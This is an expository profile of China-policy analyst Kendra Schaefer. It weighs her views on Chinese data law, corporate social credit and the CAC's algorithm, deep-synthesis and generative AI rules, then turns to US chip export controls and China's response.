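# Kendra Schaefer on Chinese AI regulation, the Chinese AI industry and chip export controls

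## Schaefer's career and her work on data law and corporate social credit

Kendra Schaefer is a partner at Trivium China, a Beijing advisory firm, where she heads research on Chinese technology policy. Her subjects include China's data laws, its social credit system for companies, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. She also covers US export controls on chips, Chinese AI firms, open models, and Beijing's limits on technology leaving the country. She usually starts with the Chinese documents, asks which agency wrote them and what it was worried about at the time, and then compares the answer with what people abroad assume.

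Schaefer came to policy from web development. She moved to China in 2002, at about 19, studied Mandarin in Beijing and built websites for foreign firms, later through her own small studio. Her U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography credits her with more than 150 digital projects, first building interfaces and then advising on how Chinese users behave. When Beijing began filtering the internet more heavily in the mid-2000s, foreign companies wanted to know the rules. She told Georgetown University's podcast *U.S.-China Nexus* that she started reading them and got hooked.

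Trivium China sells policy monitoring, custom research and subscriptions, and publishes a short daily brief for free. According to *Kendra Schaefer*, a biographical page from the Hinrich Foundation, Schaefer's team briefs investors, companies and governments, and she edits a paid daily newsletter called Tech Blips. These clients pay to learn what a rule will require of them and how firmly officials will apply it. That is probably why she writes in such detail about compliance and the motives of ministries, and less about how the same rules affect Chinese dissidents. Because Trivium sells interpretations of Chinese policy, it also has some interest in finding that policy interpretable.

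Schaefer has made much of her public argument on podcasts. In October 2019 she discussed social credit on TechNode's *China Tech Talk 86* (2019), hosted by John Artman and Matthew Brennan. That show is separate from Jordan Schneider's similarly named ChinaTalk. My Podcast Data's *ChinaTalk (Jordan Schneider)*, which lists some of that show's episodes up to 2025, doesn't include her as a guest, but she may have appeared in an episode missing from the list.

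### Regulators, laws and drafts

Three agencies matter most for her subjects. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and reviews data exports. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, including those on rare earths. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, administers the social credit data and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks.

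The CAC took shape between 2011 and 2014 as an offshoot of the propaganda department, and Schaefer says its early officials thought of the internet as a giant digital newspaper. Beijing then gave this body of censors responsibility for data security, a far more technical job. She told Georgetown University that the CAC had struggled to write good data rules, but that no regulator anywhere has done it well.

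Chinese laws come from the national legislature, the National People's Congress, or its standing committee, and are often broad. The State Council (the cabinet) and agencies such as the CAC fill in the detail through regulations and lower-level rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions". Agencies commonly publish a draft for comment first, which is not binding and can differ a good deal from the final text. Schaefer compares the two versions to work out what companies complained about. She likened Chinese regulators to startups that "fail fast and often" in *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, an April 2023 podcast from The China Project. Officials in a one-party state can revise a rule without reopening a political fight, so they publish early. A new Chinese rule may therefore be a statement of intent that officials don't yet have the means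 to enforce.

### Privacy and the market in data

Three laws form the base of China's data regime. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, the Data Security Law in 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November 2021. Schaefer points out that the last of these borrows heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because Chinese drafters did not want rules so unusual that they would cut the country off from global data flows.

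Schaefer takes the privacy clauses in these laws seriously, though foreign commentators often dismiss them as meaningless because the Chinese state watches everyone anyway. In her account, the Western idea of privacy is that the law protects a person's data from governments, hackers and marketers, while the Chinese idea is that the government and the person together protect the data from hackers and companies. She concedes that this comparison is a wild oversimplification. The state has exempted itself from the rules but has strong reason to enforce them against everyone else. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, gave a fitting example when he appeared with her on The China Project's podcast. Users may go by an alias online, but the platform must keep a record linking the alias to a real name, which officials can see but other users cannot.

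One can object that most people would not call it privacy when the most powerful party is exempt, and Schaefer does not really contest that. She makes the narrower claim that companies should expect enforcement, which is more useful to them.

Her second reading concerns data localisation, rules that keep data on servers inside China. The podcast's host, Kaiser Kuo, credited Schaefer with the view that officials saw localisation as a necessary step towards a domestic market in data. The usual view was that Beijing simply wanted to lock down user data. Schaefer had explained part of the reasoning to Mark Dreyer in *Crackdown or Reform?*, a 2021 interview for the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in China. Some data, such as state secrets or identity numbers, is dangerous to trade and worth little to the economy. Carbon emissions data carries little risk and could do a lot of good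 if companies traded it. The difficult cases are in between, such as shopping preferences, where both the risk and the value are considerable.

In 2023 Beijing created a National Data Bureau to develop the data economy, which supports Schaefer's view that officials want a market in data. It is weaker evidence about why they wrote the localisation rules, since a government can want both security and a market.

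### The 2021 crackdown and Didi

In late 2020 and 2021 Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the financial technology firm Ant, fined Alibaba and Meituan for monopolistic practices, and had the ride-hailing app Didi taken off app stores, as The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?* (2021) recounted. From outside it looked like one campaign. Schaefer told Dreyer that it was at least four, each with its own regulator:

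- the central bank was dealing with risky lending by financial technology firms;
- the market regulator was dealing with monopolies, illegal mergers and the misuse of algorithms;
- the securities regulator was dealing with foreign investment and the corporate structures that Chinese firms use to list abroad;
- the CAC and the industry ministry were dealing with data and network security.

Public anger over tutoring fees and overwork then set off further moves. Almost every strand, she argued, had been developing for five to fifteen years, but policymakers now agreed on what a modern socialist technology sector should look like, and that it should not resemble Silicon Valley. In her account, the campaigns had separate origins, and a shared political will let them move at the same time.

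Didi listed in New York in the summer of 2021 against the advice of domestic regulators, according to the South China Morning Post, and the CAC investigated it under the Cybersecurity Law. Schaefer stressed an older grievance, that only around 60% of Didi's rides complied with local licensing rules and the company had ignored those rules for years before it sought foreign capital. Officials saw that as disloyalty. She thought they wanted companies to comply first, with a foreign listing as the reward, and did not want to force them to list at home.

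The rule that followed partly supports her view. From February 2022, companies holding data on more than a million users had to pass a security review before listing abroad, but they were not banned from doing so. However, overseas listings had stopped for months beforehand because there was no procedure to follow, which for the companies affected was little different from a ban. Didi itself left the New York exchange in 2022.

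### Why data exports stalled

Schaefer also predicted in 2021 that the data strand would tighten most, with five to ten years of upheaval as companies worked out what data they held and how to send it abroad. The export rules soon tested this prediction. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* describes three routes for a company that wants to send personal information out of China. The company can pass a security assessment by the CAC, sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the CAC's provincial branch, or obtain a certificate from an accredited body. The assessment is compulsory for "important data" and for personal information that meets certain criteria. Chambers' *The Dior Case* dates the assessment rules to September 2022 and the standard contract to June 2023.

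Crowell & Moring's *In Major Win for Multinationals, China Proposes to Ease Restrictions* explains that companies had to decide for themselves, with very little guidance, whether their data was important. Shanghai approved its first two applications, from Mazda and Sephora, only in May 2023, according to Trivium China's *Shanghai CAC announces city's first data export approvals* (2023). Lawyers who spoke to ION Analytics estimated that companies had filed some 3,000 applications by mid-August 2023 and that 40 to 50 had received final approval. China Economic Review's *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications* summarises a Financial Times report that put the approval rate much higher, at about a quarter. The two counts may cover different dates or stages of review, but both indicate a large backlog.

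In the Georgetown University interview, Schaefer said that officials thought they had been specific but had not been. Nobody had defined which data was safe to send, so companies guessed. That explains most of the problem, though perhaps not all of it. Morrison Foerster's *China's Data Regulator Significantly Relaxes CBDT Regime* cites both the lack of guidance and bottlenecks inside the CAC, and clearer definitions alone would not have given the regulator more reviewers.

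In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the regime. It exempted small volumes of personal information and transfers needed for staff administration, contracts and emergencies, and extended the validity of assessments from two years to three. Trivium China (2024) wrote that companies no longer had to guess what counted as important data. Schaefer was more cautious, saying a few weeks after new guidelines came out that companies welcomed them but still found them unclear. She seems to have been right, because in April 2025 the CAC published a question-and-answer document to clear up confusion among foreign companies (Trivium China, *CAC offers clarifications on data export regime*, 2025).

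Some rules have since tightened and others have loosened, which fits Schaefer's forecast of long upheaval better than her forecast of steady tightening. Global Law Experts (2026) lists new measures for the certification route, in force since 1 January 2026; amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that strengthened enforcement; stricter guidance on car data from February; and a Shanghai pilot from April with simpler filing.

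### Corporate social credit

Before the data laws were complete, Schaefer had already spent about a year studying social credit, another way the Chinese state uses data. Western media were describing a system that gave every citizen a score. She had lived in China for most of two decades and had never heard anyone there mention one, so she read the documents. This led to her *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), a study by Trivium for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The study draws on several thousand Chinese primary sources.

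The idea of social credit dates from the late 1990s, when Premier Zhu Rongji asked a team of researchers what to do about fraud, counterfeiting and broken contracts. Their 1999 treatise started from the premise that the courts were too weak to punish most of this behaviour. They borrowed from American consumer credit, where a missed card payment can raise the price of a mortgage. The Chinese version would pool records of legal compliance instead of debts, and a violation in one field would have consequences in others. The government launched the national system in 2014.

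The corporate social credit system starts with a file on each registered company. The file holds nineteen categories of government record, such as tax arrears, licences, inspection results and penalties. Seventeen of these existed before the system, and only the blacklist and redlist records are new. Schaefer found no sign that the databases could take in facial recognition video, social media posts or shopping histories.

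Local offices collect most of the records and pass them to a national sharing platform, which the NDRC launched in 2015. By 2019, 44 agencies were contributing. About three quarters of the record types are open to the public, many through a website called Credit China.

The penalties come from blacklists. Each belongs to one agency and covers specified violations. For example, the tax authority can list a company that owes more than 100,000 yuan. By November 2019 there were forty national blacklists, and eight redlists for companies with clean records. A listing goes into the company's file, and every other agency that has agreed to honour that list adds its own sanctions. A company on the agriculture ministry's blacklist faces 25 such sanctions, including restrictions on government contracts, bond issues and subsidies. The executives responsible can be barred from buying plane or high-speed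 rail tickets.

To get off a list, a company must fix the problem, apply to the agency that listed it and usually wait at least three to six months, or up to five years in serious cases. Companies were poorly notified. Two US multinationals told Trivium that their headquarters did not know a branch had been blacklisted until the deadline for objecting had passed.

The study's best illustration is a Shanghai meat supplier owned by the American group OSI. A local television station reported in 2014 that the supplier's staff were using expired meat, and a court convicted the company in 2016. The food regulator then revoked its licences and blacklisted the company for two years and three of its managers for five years. The company appears to have effectively stopped operating. It reportedly lost six billion yuan in the year after the scandal, but nobody knows how much of the damage social credit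 caused, and a food company with a criminal conviction might well have failed without any blacklist.

Schaefer found dozens of separate grades, perhaps hundreds, rather than a single score. Regulators, industry associations and rating agencies issue them for their own purposes. The tax authority, for example, starts each company at 100 points and deducts for any of 95 violations. People tend to assume that a low grade gets a company blacklisted, when in fact the blacklisting causes the low grade. Her study also includes evidence against the claim that there is "no score". In September 2019 the NDRC announced that it had sorted 33 million companies into four bands, from "excellent" to "poor", as an overall measure of their credit. The bands mainly guide how closely local regulators watch a company, and companies could not look up their own, but they are a national grade and so resemble the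 popular idea of a single score more than that claim suggests.

She told Georgetown University that there is no national score for individuals. Some cities ran points schemes with small rewards, such as free use of shared bicycles for people who gave blood.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the technology. MERICS (2023), a German research institute on China, judged that social credit was the least digitised of China's monitoring schemes and relied heavily on people to investigate and make decisions. In the Sinica Podcast's *Governing Digital China*, Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo call it a myth that social credit resembles the television series *Black Mirror*. They divide the system into a financial and commercial part and a set of local programmes aimed at behaviour.

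Observers disagree more about the danger to foreign companies. Schaefer found no evidence that officials were applying the system unfairly to them, and no policy that singled them out. But she warned that regulators could punish US companies harder if trade tensions rose, and that pooled records would multiply the effect of any unfair penalty. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further than the study it had paid for and saw considerable risk to market access, especially once Chinese companies and trade associations helped to enforce the blacklists. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had already called the system a "wake-up call" for European business, as Fortune (2020) reported.

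Schaefer's evidence, drawn from policy documents and data catalogues, is strongest on what the system was built to do. These sources are a poor guide to how a county inspector uses discretion, and MERICS notes that reliance on human judgement leaves room for personal and political influence. The system's design is also still changing. MERICS expected a national social credit law to take years, and *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, by the marketing consultancy ChoZan, describes a 2025 guideline meant to unify the scattered pilots and strengthen their legal basis.

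Schaefer herself worries about the pooling of data, however officials use it now. She gave Georgetown University the example of a judge who imposes a heavier fine because software has predicted that the defendant will default on child support. She had no evidence that this was happening, but thought it could.

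## China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI

Between 2021 and 2023, the CAC moved from regulating data to regulating the software that uses it, and issued three sets of rules that later Chinese AI regulation builds on. Schaefer explained her interpretation of them on The China Project's podcast in late April 2023, when she and Jeremy Daum discussed the newest draft.

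The rules on recommendation algorithms came first. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022. The Stanford project DigiChina translated the final version as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Platforms must favour content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest.

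The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in the legal database AGORA, took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for making or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm. Providers must verify users' identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and label content that might mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned.

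The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final "interim measures" took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", use training data from lawful sources and take responsibility for the output as its producers.

Officials signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the rules already covered chatbots, since their definition includes "question-and-answer dialogues". Schaefer thought the CAC wrote new rules partly to emphasize that chatbots were covered, and partly to deal with training data, which she said the earlier rules left out. The earlier rules do have a short article on training data, but it concerns only security and personal information.

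### Regulating what an algorithm does

Schaefer's central claim was that Chinese regulators look at what an algorithm does, regardless of which product uses it. In her paraphrase, the rules cover any algorithm that takes in a constant stream of data from a large group of users and makes recommendations from it. This includes more than the online shopping and social media algorithms that most people think of when they hear "recommendation algorithm".

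Her example was food delivery. If a driver runs several red lights and completes a trip in 15 minutes, the app then uses 15 minutes as the expected time, so the next driver has to run the lights too or be late. A video app also uses the behaviour of some users to decide what to show others. The products have little in common, but their algorithms do similar things, so a single set of rules can cover both.

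The legal text supports her, because it lists five kinds of algorithm rather than products: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the recommendation rules in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) as aimed at one "application" of AI. His apparent disagreement with Schaefer is mostly about vocabulary, because he is contrasting a use of AI with AI in general, while Schaefer is contrasting a function with a finished product.

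Sheehan's history does suggest that regulators built up this broad scope bit by bit. The recommendation rules grew out of official anger at the news app Toutiao, whose founder said in 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief. The clause on workers followed a 2020 investigation in the magazine *Renwu*, which described delivery drivers running red lights to meet their deadlines. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the public outcry had prompted the clause.

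The deep synthesis rules began as a response to face-swapping videos. In May 2020 the research arm of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake" and describing many legitimate uses for the technology. The CAC adopted the term along with a much wider definition. Sheehan thinks Tencent may have helped bring more of its own industry under the rules, though regulators may have planned a broad scope anyway.

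Whether the rules apply to an algorithm also depends on who uses it. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University pointed out that the rules cover online services and are not meant for government bodies. If a police force and a delivery company used the same kind of dispatch algorithm, only the company would have to comply.

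### Censorship and consumer protection

Schaefer said that nearly all Chinese internet policy contains "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour", meaning consumer protection and state control over information. She takes the consumer protection as seriously here as in the privacy laws.

Other observers give control more weight. Writing about the 2023 draft, ChinaTalk argued that the Communist Party puts control of information ahead of innovation, and that this could leave China a step behind in AI. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how the state uses language models to automate censorship and strengthen surveillance. This is evidence more about the government's own use of AI than about these rules, which leave that use untouched. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan called information control "a central goal of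 all three measures", but also listed their protections for workers and consumers.

His later history supports the critics on what came first. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a news story, but Toutiao let an algorithm choose the stories. Deepfakes are a partial exception, because the first Chinese deepfake scandal, in 2019, involved an actress's face and raised questions about copyright and people's rights over their own image.

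The protections still had some effect. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop setting times by "the strictest algorithm", and an engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan says in its public filing that it calculates four delivery times and gives the driver the longest. Sheehan could not establish whether drivers were better off, and anecdotal evidence suggested that their work was still gruelling. Drivers were not free to organise for more protection, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

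Some of the consumer protections are also weak. The final recommendation rules dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, doubted that many people would switch off recommendations on the video app Douyin, since the recommendations are the reason to use it. Where the rules set their own fine, the maximum is 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform.

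Schaefer is right that the protections against companies are real. But "a little bit" of each makes protection and control of content sound equally important, and the history suggests that control was the main purpose and that most of the protections came later.

### How fast the rules change

The AI rules are a good test of Schaefer's view that Chinese regulators publish early and revise often. The deep synthesis rules were three months old when the CAC published a draft covering much the same technology, which surprised even Daum. He recalled Bill Clinton's remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. He thought China keeps adding nails as the internet changes shape. He regarded the AI draft as a patch for an immediate problem and warned foreigners not to confuse such patches with long-term plans like the one for a data market.

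The generative AI measures went from draft to final text in three months, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls "an unusually quick turnaround". Sheehan describes Chinese technology rules as highly iterative, often on purpose. The CAC first tried to regulate both deepfakes and recommendation systems in late 2019, found the results too vague and started again.

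Schaefer attributes this speed to one-party rule. Chinese regulators do avoid a public fight in a legislature, but Sheehan describes a good deal of argument during drafting. The CAC sends a draft to its other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. The market regulator became a co-signatory of the recommendation rules and probably requested the clause against monopolies that was added to the final text.

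Preparation can also be slow. Five years passed between the party newspaper's first attack on Toutiao's approach and the final rules on recommendation algorithms. Schaefer's description fits the drafting of rules, especially after a shock like ChatGPT, better than the policymaking behind them.

### The demand for accurate training data

The most disputed clause in the April 2023 draft concerned the data used to train models. Developers had to "be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", in the translation by DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Schaefer explained, simplifying heavily, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT by feeding it the internet. The internet is full of false or biased material, so no developer could train on it and guarantee this. She also asked who would decide what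 counted as accurate or objective.

Daum confirmed that the law defined neither word. In his example, a copy of an old master's painting of a unicorn may be accurate, but it is false because unicorns don't exist. He also found the copyright clause circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright without settling whether training on a protected work infringes copyright. He wondered whether a developer would need the consent of every passer-by in a street photograph.

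Schaefer agreed with him that the draft was unworkable, and said Chinese companies could not legally compete with foreign ones under it. She expected them to complain to the CAC. Depending on the final text, she thought companies would probably use generative AI for narrow business purposes in the short to medium term. A carmaker, for example, could train a model on its own anonymised customer data for one defined task that regulators could check. Kaiser Kuo objected that using such powerful technology for such small tasks would be like shooting a fly with a shotgun. Daum expected AI content to spread through Chinese social media anyway, because people wanted it and because officials enforce speech rules mainly when something causes a disturbance.

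The final text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Different people translated the two versions, so a change from "veracity" to "truth" may mean nothing. The verbs and the scope did change:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "be able to ensure" veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "employ effective measures to increase" quality, truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity |
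| Generated content | "shall be true and accurate" | "employ effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Prohibited output | filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | every service offered to the public | services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
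| Systems not offered to the public | no explicit exemption | explicitly exempt |
| Users' real names | required | no separate clause, though the deep synthesis rules still require identity checks |

The final rules require developers to make an effort where the draft required them to guarantee a result. Zhang (2023), in *China*, a note for the Law Library of Congress, writes that the CAC also dropped the draft's own fine of up to 100,000 yuan. A new article lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

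Schaefer was therefore right that regulators would relax the text where companies found it impossible to comply. The companies' complaints were probably not the only reason for the changes. Sheehan writes that economic and technological changes were altering how officials weighed political security against AI development, and that ministries fought over the text. According to a later Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), Beijing loosened restrictions from 2022 to early 2025 to help the economy grow.

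The final measures also removed the obstacle to training on the open internet, though some limits remained. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed requiring that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. These thresholds allow for some failure, though they apply to objectionable content rather than false content.

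Her forecast of narrow business uses was less accurate, judging by her own later research. In Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she found that about 54% of the generative AI tools registered by April 2025 were general-purpose or made images, sound or video. Healthcare and education together accounted for about 11%. However, her forecast was conditional on the final text, which turned out milder. The register also leaves out most systems that companies use only internally, so it can't be used to measure how common those became.

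### Labels and anonymity

On the podcast, Daum distinguished two kinds of label that content may need under the deep synthesis rules. One is visible, so that readers or viewers know a machine made the content. The other is hidden, and may be in the code behind an image or text, so that investigators can find out which tool produced it. The rules forbid anyone from using technical means to remove or conceal either label.

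Schaefer connected the hidden label to a principle she sees throughout Chinese internet regulation, that everyone and everything online should have a responsible party. Users register on websites with a phone number, which they need their national ID to get. Connected cars carry a chip registered to the owner. A label that identifies the service that made a video extends the same idea to machines. She thought the labeling requirement would be much harder to enforce, because a piece of content is harder to track than a SIM card or a user account.

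She was especially doubtful about labelling text. A chatbot can put a notice beside its answer, but the notice is lost once the user copies the answer into another program. Daum asked whether he would be liable for reposting such a passage if he had never seen the label. Schaefer expected the CAC to settle these questions by telling companies one at a time what they had got wrong, and perhaps to clarify the rule afterwards.

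The CAC did write more detailed rules. Sidley's *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is an English version of labelling measures that officials issued in March 2025 and that took effect on 1 September. The measures build on all three earlier sets of rules. Generated text must carry a notice or symbol at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or the interface must display one. Files that users copy, download or export must contain the visible label. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for that label and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated.

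This answers part of Schaefer's objection, since the file itself must now include the label and platforms must check for it. But someone who copies a few paragraphs from a chat window can still delete the notice, and pasted text has no metadata. Her point about anonymity has held up better. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record, for at least six months, of who received it.

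### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rules also created the algorithm registry, which the deep synthesis and generative AI rules later extended. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Under the original procedure, it has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider displays on its website or app.

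The public sees only part of each filing. Sheehan found from the CAC's user manual that companies must also list their training datasets and say whether the algorithm uses biometric or identity data. He traces the idea of a registry to two possible sources. A Chinese legal scholar called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, an expert also pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by public agencies. The Chinese registry instead covers the algorithms of private companies.

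Filing is officially a formality, but in 2023 officials began accepting generative AI models only once they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made the registry work much like a licensing system. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing", which fits Schaefer's description of Chinese regulators.

Schaefer saw that the registry was also a public list of China's generative AI tools. With research help from Ruby Qiu, she combined the CAC's records up to April 2025 into one spreadsheet, which Trivium made free to download. The spreadsheet lists 3,739 tools, 3,234 from the deep synthesis register and 505 from the newer register for generative AI services. Many are simple, such as a program that makes product pictures for online shops.

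Thirteen foreign multinationals account for 19 records, or 0.5%. IKEA, for instance, registered a shopping assistant, and HP registered the Chinese version of its AI helper. Only the Australian design company Canva had registered a tool for other developers to build on. Schaefer concluded that foreign firms were using AI to support their existing business in China and were not really competing in the AI market. She blamed technical and regulatory barriers in China and political risk in their home countries.

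State-affiliated organisations hold about 834 records, or 22%. Schaefer included state-owned enterprises, public laboratories and state media in this group, but also private companies in which a state fund had a small stake, so the figure is not the share the government controls. She counted Huawei and ByteDance as private, and acknowledged that others would not.

She was open about the weaknesses of her method. She identified state ties by running queries in bulk and checking a sample. She used the AI model DeepSeek to sort the tools by industry, then reviewed 500 of its choices. The data probably contains some duplicates, and at least one sum is wrong: the report lists 75 tools in total for the three state telecoms companies, but the separate figures add up to 85. None of this would change the finding that foreign firms are almost absent. The 22% figure is a rougher estimate, as she acknowledged.

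The CAC's own totals are lower. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) gives the total at the end of March 2025, while Trivium's data had 505 in the same category a few weeks later. The difference may arise because officials count models separately from apps that run on a model somebody else has filed. Both counts have grown fast. China Daily reported 64 registered services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. According to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the capital had more than 200 registered models by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, which implies nearly 700 nationwide.

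## US chip export controls and China's response

The US government has for years used export controls to try to keep the best chips from Chinese AI developers. Schaefer accepts that the controls hurt Chinese chipmakers, but thinks the way Washington used them pushed China to stop depending on American technology.

### The controls since 2018

*Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs* (Kuo, 2025) traces the controls to 2018, when the first Trump administration stopped sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and took action against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the approach from single companies to the whole country. It banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, restricted more chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from working on advanced chips in China.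 According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, one aim of these rules was to strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

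Policy on individual chips then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the limits, and in July it allowed them again. On 8 December Trump announced that vetted Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a 25% charge going to the US Treasury. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

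In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again, this time on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

### Two questions about chips

On The China Project's podcast in April 2023, Kuo asked Schaefer how badly the controls would harm Chinese AI. She replied that people were confusing two questions. The first was whether the controls would hurt China's ability to make advanced chips, and she thought they already had. The second was whether a shortage of chips would seriously damage China's AI ambitions. She had no firm answer to that, saying that nobody knew how much computing power a competitive model would need, or whether a country needed three such models or fifty.

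Meanwhile, Chinese companies had ways to delay the effects of the controls. They could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because the controls covered chip sales but not the use of chips over the internet. They could also buy through subsidiaries. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* reports that in 2023 the speech recognition firm iFlytek could rent Nvidia's A100 through cloud providers, and that the facial recognition firm SenseTime faced accusations of buying banned parts through intermediaries.

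Schaefer added a third possibility that she said nobody talked about, a state project called the National Unified Computing Power Network. China's big technology firms are on the east coast, where data centres were overloaded and ran on coal power. Data centres in the west had renewable power but few customers. The government planned to link eight clusters of data centres with fast fibre-optic cable and use a software platform to send jobs, particularly AI training, to centres with spare capacity. This could put idle chips to use but would not increase the number of chips available. The project was in its infancy in 2023.

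Schaefer did not think any of this was sustainable. Each new generation of Nvidia chips was much faster than the last, so China would fall further behind every year unless it built up its own industry in time or there was a breakthrough in chip design or materials. She said the mood in Chinese policy circles was "we're in trouble".

### The cloud route narrows

Renting chips through the cloud stayed legal for another three and a half years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire said that the Chinese firm DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, conceded that this was a large loophole. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that the House of Representatives had twice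 passed bills to close it, but the first stalled in the Senate.

BIS (2026) said it issued the November rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

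This limit is tight for anyone training a leading model, though smaller rentals remain legal. A Chinese company could in principle spread its work over many unconnected data centres, but training works best when the chips are close together. The rule supports Schaefer's view that renting could only help temporarily, although it helped for longer than she seemed to expect.

On paper, US rules already restricted Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply these chips to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the company is. That requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so it still applied after the Trump administration decided not to enforce that rule.

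### Fixed limits and a way out

By July 2025 Schaefer had a fuller criticism of American strategy. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which covered speeding up American AI development, building data centres and power supply, and dealing with other countries. She discussed the plan on 31 July in *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, a Trivium China podcast episode.

Schaefer thought the plan confirmed a change of strategy. Biden's officials had tried to keep all advanced AI chips out of China. Trump's officials, as she understood them, wanted to sell as much American technology as possible to everyone and withhold only the best from China. Chinese firms would get enough computing power to stay customers, but not enough to catch up, and Chinese chipmakers would struggle to win market share.

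The plan only partly supports this reading. McGuire pointed out on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the plan describes computing power as a strategic resource that the US must keep from its adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with selling them chips. Schaefer noted that it also called for new controls on components for chipmaking machines. She said that American officials might describe this as closing loopholes, but that Beijing had seen earlier efforts to close loopholes as a major expansion of the controls.

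Schaefer thought that selling China slightly older technology would have worked well if Washington had started with it. She would have had the US set a few fixed limits, for instance on the two latest generations of a product, and tell Beijing what it had to do to have them lifted. "We never gave China an off ramp," she said. In her view, because the pressure only increased, China had good reason to look for other suppliers and none to change its behaviour.

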